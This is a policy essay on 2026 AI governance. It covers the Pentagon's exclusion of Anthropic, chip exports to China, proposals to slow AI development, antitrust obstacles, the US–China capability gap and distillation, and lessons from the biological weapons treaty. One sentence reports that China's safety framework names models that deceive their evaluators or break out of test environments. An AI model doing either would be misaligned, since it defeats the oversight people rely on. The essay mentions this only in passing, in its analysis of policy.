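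Anthropic kept some bargaining power because its technology was so good. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos despite the ban. A leading company can apparently refuse some of its government's demands, but it may lose that freedom if it falls behind.

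### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge also found that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The department could still choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

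On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the department's designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

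The two courts also drew different conclusions from what appears to be the same episode. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The district judge had considered a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

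If the appeals ruling stands, the department may be able to exclude any company whose models can refuse a lawful request, possibly including those that rely on their own safety software, as OpenAI does. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This may overstate the danger, since the department accepted OpenAI's safeguards. But companies now know that they could be excluded for refusing a request.

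On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

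The California injunction blocks the broader designation, but the appeals ruling lets the department exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic has kept its two limits, but it has not stopped the military from using other companies' models on looser terms.

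In March, researchers at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Their employers' agreements with the department still went ahead, which fits Leung's prediction that researchers' influence would shrink.

### Selling chips to China

Nvidia, the leading maker of advanced AI chips, wanted fewer limits on chip exports than security officials did. The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia then designed a processor called the H20 to meet the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China. Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed this decision three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments.

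In December 2025, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department began to review applications to export such chips case by case instead of presuming it would reject them. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions. Independent testers had to check the chips in the United States, exports could not reduce the supply to American customers, and the chips faced a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.

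Up to a third of the chips sold in the United States and China combined could therefore go to China. The limit rises with American sales, so it protects the American share of the chips but sets no fixed cap on the number China can buy. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in the sales.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports, meant to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips, give that argument some support. But more American chips would also immediately give Chinese AI developers more computing power, so even if Huang is right, the sales may not have made the United States safer.

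Some officials had also become keen to approve the sales. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nobody outside the administration can tell how much of the change was due to Nvidia's lobbying and how much to Trump's negotiations with Xi.

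| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The United States halts AI chip exports to China |
| July 2025 | It lets Nvidia resume sales of the H20 |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins case-by-case review of H200 exports |
| 16 November 2026 | The department restricts exports to five more countries to close a loophole |
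| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping these licensed chips to China |

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 and related licensed chips to Chinese customers. The United States had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but around 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia had stopped shipping and did not explain why. Both governments were now limiting the trade, the United States to protect its security and China to build up its own chip industry. This kind of restraint does not require the two governments to reach an agreement, but either could end it.

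The November rule, which dealt with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The Commerce Department issued it a week after Huang resigned over a scandal that increased concern about Chinese access to Nvidia's chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. On the same day, Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing".

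### Three plans for AI companies

President Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The law Amodei proposed in November would bind all the leading developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

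| | White House accord | Amodei's proposal | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |
| Main demands | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | A ban on superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development |
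| Power to stop development | None | Government could block risky training | The law itself would forbid it, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would be created |
| Status in early December 2026 | Six companies had agreed to act by 31 December | Not yet law | Introduced but not passed |

The six companies in the accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). They can keep these promises without slowing down. But auditors could make later pacing easier to sustain if they let companies see each other's progress sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests.

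Anthropic cites careless competitors as its reason for not promising to pause alone. Amodei's proposal would bind American competitors but not Chinese ones. Sanders and Casar's bill would do much more to stop dangerous work in the United States, but its breadth makes it harder to pass. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

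Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him.

A binding law can also have weak penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. A company that expects to earn much more than the fine by breaking the rules may treat it as a business expense, although it would also have to consider its reputation.

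### Why a private agreement is risky

Companies could try to slow down together without waiting for Congress, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. They could see an agreement to train or release fewer models that way. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

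A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so the society could not defend its ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

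On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the plaintiffs cited the company leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal deal. They may struggle to prove that such a deal existed. Each company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even after watching its rivals do so, and competitors may jointly ask the government for a law. Companies face the greatest legal risk when they promise each other that they will slow down.

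Yet rivals that want to agree on a pace of development would probably have to discuss it. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Both could be right, because companies can probably share ways of testing for dangerous behaviour without a waiver, but an agreement on when to train the next model would be much harder to defend.

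The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give companies cover to fix prices or keep out new competitors. But guidance would only tell companies what the government was likely to prosecute, and customers could still sue.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could also help companies agree to slow AI development. One section gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The government would first have to decide that slower AI development served national defence, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of thinking so.

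### Who gains from safety rules?

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping rules to serve itself instead of the public. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of using safety to protect its position.

The accusation that regulation protects established companies has a sound economic basis. A rule that costs each company $20 million a year takes 0.04 percent of revenue from a firm with $50 billion in revenue and 20 percent from a firm with $100 million. Established companies can also help write the tests that newcomers must pass. A pause that keeps every company in its current position also benefits the leader.

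Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by exempting small companies, as New York did. Amodei's proposed wait would affect the leader first, since it would apply only once a company had a much stronger model. Followers could narrow the gap during that wait, although they would face the same wait when they reached that point. Anthropic would also have to accept evaluators in its offices and let the government block its training runs. It would be unusual for a company to request this if it only wanted to keep out competitors.

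None of this shows that Amodei's motives are unselfish, but a rule can reduce danger even when its author profits from it. Critics would do better to ask whether a cheaper rule could make the public as safe, and whether his company also supports the parts of the rule that would cost it the most. Sanders and Casar's bill is much harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would stop the leading companies' most valuable work.

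Companies can also use their influence to weaken safety rules. Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell more chips, and the government then relaxed its limits. Anyone who distrusts rules that a company supports because officials depend on industry has equal reason to distrust the removal of rules that a company opposes.

### When government pressure produces restraint

Government pressure is most likely to increase restraint when it applies to every serious competitor and companies lose more by ignoring it than by obeying it. A company can then hold back without losing business to a less careful rival. Chip controls partly meet this test, since they apply to all American sellers. The White House accord covers many of the leading companies, but they would lose little by breaking it.

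The same government can reduce restraint when it is a customer. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on AI than Anthropic did, and it could reward any supplier that agreed. This pressure works best when the customer has several suppliers to choose from, so competition between companies makes it easier for a buyer to avoid the limits some of them would set.

The Trump administration has asked AI companies to hire safety auditors while punishing Anthropic for keeping a safeguard. These actions are less contradictory than they seem, because an auditor may reduce the risk of an accident that nobody wants, whereas Anthropic's limits would have prevented uses that the department wanted to keep available.

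Congress could settle that dispute for every supplier. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Congress banned fully autonomous killing and AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude both, and no company would lose military business by refusing them.

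## What a slowdown by the United States would do to China's progress

Congress can order American AI companies to slow down, but not Chinese ones. Opponents of a slowdown conclude that China would overtake the United States. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium in September 2026 because it would give up the country's competitive edge. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), David Sacks said in June that the American lead was only six to nine months.

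In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, challenged this objection's assumption that Chinese companies would keep up their present pace if American ones slowed. It argued that Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, so slower American progress would probably slow them too. It concluded that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China and probably stay ahead. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, likewise argue that the gap after a slowdown matters more than the gap today.

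### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability and dates each model by its public release. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the average, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

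Most other estimates from 2026 put Chinese AI four to nine months behind American AI. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A US government testing centre found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre may have a political agenda. A joint American and British assessment, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, was probably about six months behind in cyber skills.

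Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, describes the gap as "effectively closed" because the best American model led by just 2.7 percent in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). Both findings can be right, because a few percentage points on a test can take months to gain. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

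### What chips and copying contribute

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese rivals. It calculates that this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead.

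Copying helps explain why the real gap is shorter. In distillation, a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. American companies have to teach their models new skills through expensive trial and error, while a company that distils can start from the results. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

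The Institute for Progress used evidence from such experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison fits the arithmetic above, because four times as many chips would remove two of the four doublings.

ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following is somewhat larger. It calls this "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader to reduce wind resistance. A follower can buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price, use methods others have already proved, and hire people who know them. Some also steal secrets.

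The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of 16. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of about five. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares companies with a roughly tenfold difference. The table applies 3.25 months per doubling to all three ratios and assumes a real gap of seven months.

| US advantage in computing power | Expected lead from computing power alone | Left for copying and other advantages to explain |
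|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |

If the true ratio is nearer five, Chinese companies may owe most of their progress to their own chips and researchers, and a US slowdown would do little to slow them.

It is unclear from direct evidence how much distillation narrows the gap between American and Chinese AI. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, it saved computing power several-fold on a science test and at least a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold disadvantage "several times" without closing it. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The Institute for Progress's estimate matches his, but Khan has written for the institute,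 so the two estimates may not be independent.

### Limiting development or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two policies. One would restrict the inputs to AI development, for instance by limiting companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. The other would let development continue but make companies spend longer testing new models before releasing them.

Suppose China starts 6.5 months behind the United States, with progress measured in months at the normal American pace. If a law halves the speed of American development for a year, the best American model ends the year six months behind where it would otherwise have been. If companies instead develop at full speed but delay each release by six months, the public also gets models six months late, while the companies have much better ones in private.

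The effect of a U.S. slowdown on the gap between American and Chinese AI depends on how much progress Chinese companies would lose by having less advanced American models to learn from.

| Progress China loses over the year | Gap to the best US model if development is at half speed | Gap to the best US model if releases are six months late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 9.5 months |
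| 6 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

The middle row follows from the Institute for Progress's estimate, if copying always takes China halfway from what it could build alone to the best released American model. ChinaTalk's example of a release delay is closer to the bottom row. ChinaTalk assumes that following American companies saves Chinese companies about six months, and that an extra six-month delay would set them back by roughly the same amount.

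In every row, a release delay leaves the United States six months further ahead than a limit on development, because American companies have done work they have not yet released. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, and limits on development to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

But a release delay does much less for safety, because dangerous capabilities keep growing at the same rate inside the companies. It would also hide each American company's progress from the others for longer, which makes pacing less stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

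In the middle row, adding a six-month release delay to a year at half speed would widen the gap from 3.5 months to 5, because Chinese companies would learn from older models.

A limit on computing power would reduce the American lead by less than its size suggests. Halving American computing power would remove one doubling and cut the lead from 13 months to 9.75. If copying still recovered half of the lead, the visible gap would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. But copying might still recover the full 6.5 months, in which case cutting computing power by three-quarters would eliminate the visible gap.

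Some of the chips that American companies gave up might also serve Chinese customers. 80,000 Hours points out that American companies currently want more chips than they can get, so a chip that isn't sold to China is sold to another buyer. A limit on American use would weaken that demand, and keeping chips from China would depend more on export controls.

How long a slowdown lasts matters at least as much as how strict it is. If the United States slowed to half speed, China would catch up after 13 months with entirely independent progress, or after 26 months if half its progress came from copying. Some safety rules would slow the United States far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that requiring companies to publish safety policies and test for mass-casualty risks would cost too little to change the outcome.

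### Reasons to expect China to keep going

Kimi K3 is the best recent evidence that Chinese companies can advance without much help. Moonshot, which developed it, had about 300 employees, and the model came close to the leading American ones. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who wrote that the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers saw little evidence for the US government's claims of copying. However, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so it did not show that China had started to catch up faster.

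*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that data from frontier models gives a follower a useful start but is not the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* explains that independent Chinese developers use this data because they lack other sources, whereas the large technology companies have their own. A US slowdown might therefore hold back Moonshot, an independent developer, more than ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

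ByteDance has already chosen to rely less on American models. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models. A Chinese technology blog paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation could close the gap but would make it difficult to "truly surpass" the leaders. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. The company can withstand this because it has other income. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that avoiding the White House's anger was another reported motive.

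American efforts to stop copying could push more Chinese companies to do their own research. In the arithmetic above, ending copying completely would double the American lead at every point in a half-speed slowdown, but China would still draw level after 26 months, because that date depends only on its independent work. If losing access made Chinese companies invest more in their own research, China could catch up sooner. The Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting off their rivals.

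Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of mass copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data. ChinaTalk doubts the drop will last. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a model that writes software has to show its code and the steps it takes, even if its reasoning is hidden.

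This crackdown could be the best test yet of how much copying matters. If the Institute for Progress is right and the new defences hold, the gap should grow towards 13 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that it might have been heading towards nine by November, and Zhipu AI had reportedly delayed releases. But the United States was also restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and the Zhipu delays were blamed on a chip shortage, so a wider gap would not show that copying had kept it narrow.

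The Institute for Progress's own researchers are more cautious about a slowdown than ChinaTalk. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh the drawbacks. They recommend preparing for one, and want the United States to extend its lead first so that it has more time to manage the risks.

### What each government wants and fears

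American officials often describe AI as a contest. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI companies held accountable for what they create, but also thinks staying ahead of China is important.

Chinese leaders put more emphasis on self-reliance and on spreading AI. In a major speech in July, Xi Jinping spoke about open-source AI and partnerships with developing countries (ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*). According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to seek an independent chip supply and cheaper computing, and China leads in AI for physical machines. China's free models also extend its influence. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face are now built on a Chinese one, according to Trivium China's *China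 Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

Chinese and American lists of AI dangers have grown more alike. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published by a national standards committee, names recursive self-improvement and models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. American companies worry about all three. But China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has other priorities too. In September Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, for example by spreading rumours with fake audio and video. Chen also named Claude and GPT as tools that could help attackers find weaknesses in software.

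Under the Framework, developers should check safety during training, but this is only guidance. Technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules are mainly in the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. These apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. They set requirements for training data and allow regulators to inspect the data and algorithms. Some services also need a security assessment before launch.

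Neither document gives an outside evaluator an ongoing place inside a company during development, an arrangement Amodei has proposed for American companies. The binding rules also have a gap for open-weight models, because publishing a model for download may not count as providing a service. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do little to withdraw it.

China has shown that it can slow its companies down. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the new rules and worked through the first approvals. Approval has since become more like registration, and most of the required testing concerns political and social content. Beijing therefore has the officials and legal powers to delay a release, but it has used them mainly to control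 information and has yet to show that it would use them against the dangers listed in the Framework.

### How Beijing answered the call to slow down

When Amodei called for pacing AI development in September 2026, he also asked Washington to tighten chip controls, stop unauthorised distillation and prevent the theft of models. He wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so they would have room to slow down. Beijing saw this as a safety proposal from a competitor who also wanted to hold China back.

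On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Trivium China, an advisory firm, interprets this as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown. Zhao reads it more narrowly, as an objection to how Americans had framed the issue. The quoted words fit Zhao's reading better, since Guo did not address any particular mechanism.

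State media were blunter. China Daily called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit". Two days after Guo spoke, Global Times published Qi's article, in which Chinese experts argued that American companies asking for a slowdown and officials refusing one both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to stop while it continued.

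Ma was wrong about the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI each accepted some delay in 2026. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, because a leader gains from a pause that preserves its lead, as the model of Roussel and colleagues shows, and Amodei had asked for measures that would enlarge that lead. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

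The Trump administration justified its refusal to slow down by saying that China was not slowing down. Each government could thus cite the other's refusal as a reason to continue, although neither had offered to stop if the other did.

In September, after a weekend of negotiations that Bessent described as "very successful", the two governments announced a new dialogue on AI. The United States also proposed that each country notify the other of certain AI incidents that affect national security. Xi and Trump discussed the dialogue again in Washington, during Xi's first state visit to the White House in more than a decade. Days later, the host of Trivium China's podcast said it was still unclear exactly what the dialogue would involve. The first session was due in November.

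Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents and attacks by criminals or other non-state groups as subjects for the talks. These are promising starting points, because neither government gains when a third party uses AI against it. Limits on the most advanced models would be much harder to negotiate because they would directly affect the balance of power. Even a system for reporting incidents could fail when it was most needed. Schaefer thinks a major security incident might persuade Beijing to restrict open-weight models but, based on its handling of COVID-19, expects it to keep the details to itself.

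### Who benefits from calling it a race

The United States and China do compete in some respects. Both governments have restricted the chip trade for strategic reasons, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the country may push harder towards AGI. Chinese companies also want to surpass American ones, as Zhang's instructions to ByteDance show.

There is less evidence that both governments have the same goal. Brookings argues that the word "race" oversimplifies two countries with different aims. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that the winner takes everything, because the leading model changes often and cheap alternatives soon follow. China's government has also let companies give away their best models, an odd choice if it expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest. Dean Ball of OpenAI attributes most of this to Beijing's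 failure to see the danger. If Ball is right, Beijing's behaviour could change once it understands more.

Several of those who warn about the race have a stake in how the government responds. Jensen Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind" while asking to sell it more chips. Sacks said "every month counts" but pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. 80,000 Hours cites a New York Times finding that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy, although he says ethics officials approved the arrangement. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and it would gain customers if Chinese competitors could no longer copy its models. Chinese state media also have an interest, because portraying American policy as containment makes Beijing's own restrictions easier to defend.

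An interested party may still be right about the danger, so the specific claims are worth checking. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines several that people use to argue that China is about to win. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, although some prominent researchers have returned to China.

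Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel comfortable slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer. Without one, a government can always say that it needs to get further ahead first. If the government decided that it needed a lead of at least three months, then by the arithmetic above it could develop at half speed for at most about 14 months if half of China's progress comes from copying, or about seven months if none does.

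## How the least willing state sets the terms of a treaty

When an agreement needs every important state, the one that gains least from it can demand weaker terms or block it. Governments have faced this problem in talks on biological weapons, human cloning and autonomous weapons. The United States and China would both have to accept any treaty that slowed the most advanced AI, so either could refuse terms the other wanted.

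The illustrative payoffs below show what three states would gain from different agreements.

| Agreement | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voluntary guidelines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Binding rules without inspections | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Binding rules with inspections | 6 | 5 | −2 |

C would rather have no agreement than accept inspections. It does best with voluntary guidelines, and if it holds out for them, A and B may have to settle for guidelines, which are worth only 1 to each of them. A and B could offer C something worth more than 3 in return for accepting inspections, and they could still gain, because inspections are worth 9 more to them in total than guidelines.

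The other states could also sign a treaty without C, but it may be worth little to them if C's weapons are the ones they fear. C also has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance, since the others cannot see how much it would actually gain or lose from a treaty.

A single industry may account for much of the least willing state's reluctance. Companies that expect inspections to hurt them will lobby hard against a treaty, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one that the president has signed.

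States refuse treaties for different reasons. One way to identify a state's reason is to ask whether it would agree if inspections were perfect, cost nothing and revealed no secrets. If so, the obstacle is distrust or weak verification; otherwise, it is the state's priorities.

### Why states gave up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence, whatever the Soviet Union did. American officials saw little military use for these weapons, so they expected to lose little by giving them up alone. Germs take days to work and the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States could already answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that continuing American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

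In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons, because armies valued chemical weapons more and would be slower to give them up. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both until March 1971, when it accepted the British approach. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A country may therefore produce a germ to make vaccines but not to make weapons.

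The Soviet Union would agree only to a biological weapons treaty with almost no means of enforcement. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate claims that a country had used biological weapons. Under the final text, a country that suspects a breach can only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections on its territory. The United States doubted that inspections would work and did not think biological weapons were important enough to insist on inspections.

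The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start, although it was one of the three governments that kept the official text. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that passed for a civilian drug enterprise. The wider weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

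Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons. They assumed that the Americans had only hidden their work better. Distrust, which inspections in both countries might have reduced, was probably only part of the reason the Soviet programme continued. The programme also gave generals another strategic weapon and brought biologists money and prestige, and it lasted two decades without any good evidence of an American equivalent.

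For the same two decades, the United States held back while its main rival raced, and it suffered no obvious harm. Its nuclear weapons helped make that restraint safe. A state without a similar deterrent would have taken a much greater risk by holding back.

### Why the inspection protocol failed

Governments returned to inspections after the Cold War. In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, and in March 2001 the chair of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, each country would declare the laboratories and factories most useful to a weapons programme. International inspectors would visit declared sites chosen at random, ask questions when a declaration looked wrong, and investigate suspected violations.

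On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not expose cheats and would do little to deter them, but would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

The first objection was reasonable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one site in 200 hides weapons work, a visit to that site finds signs of it 30 percent of the time, and a visit to an innocent site wrongly arouses suspicion 5 percent of the time. If inspectors visited all 200 sites, they could expect about ten false alarms and would have only a 30 percent chance of a true one, so about 97 percent of alarms would be false.

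Supporters also had a reasonable answer. A guilty site that received one such visit a year would have an 83 percent chance of arousing suspicion at least once in five years, compared with 23 percent for an innocent site. A government planning a secret programme would have to take that chance seriously, or move the work to an undeclared site and risk an investigation.

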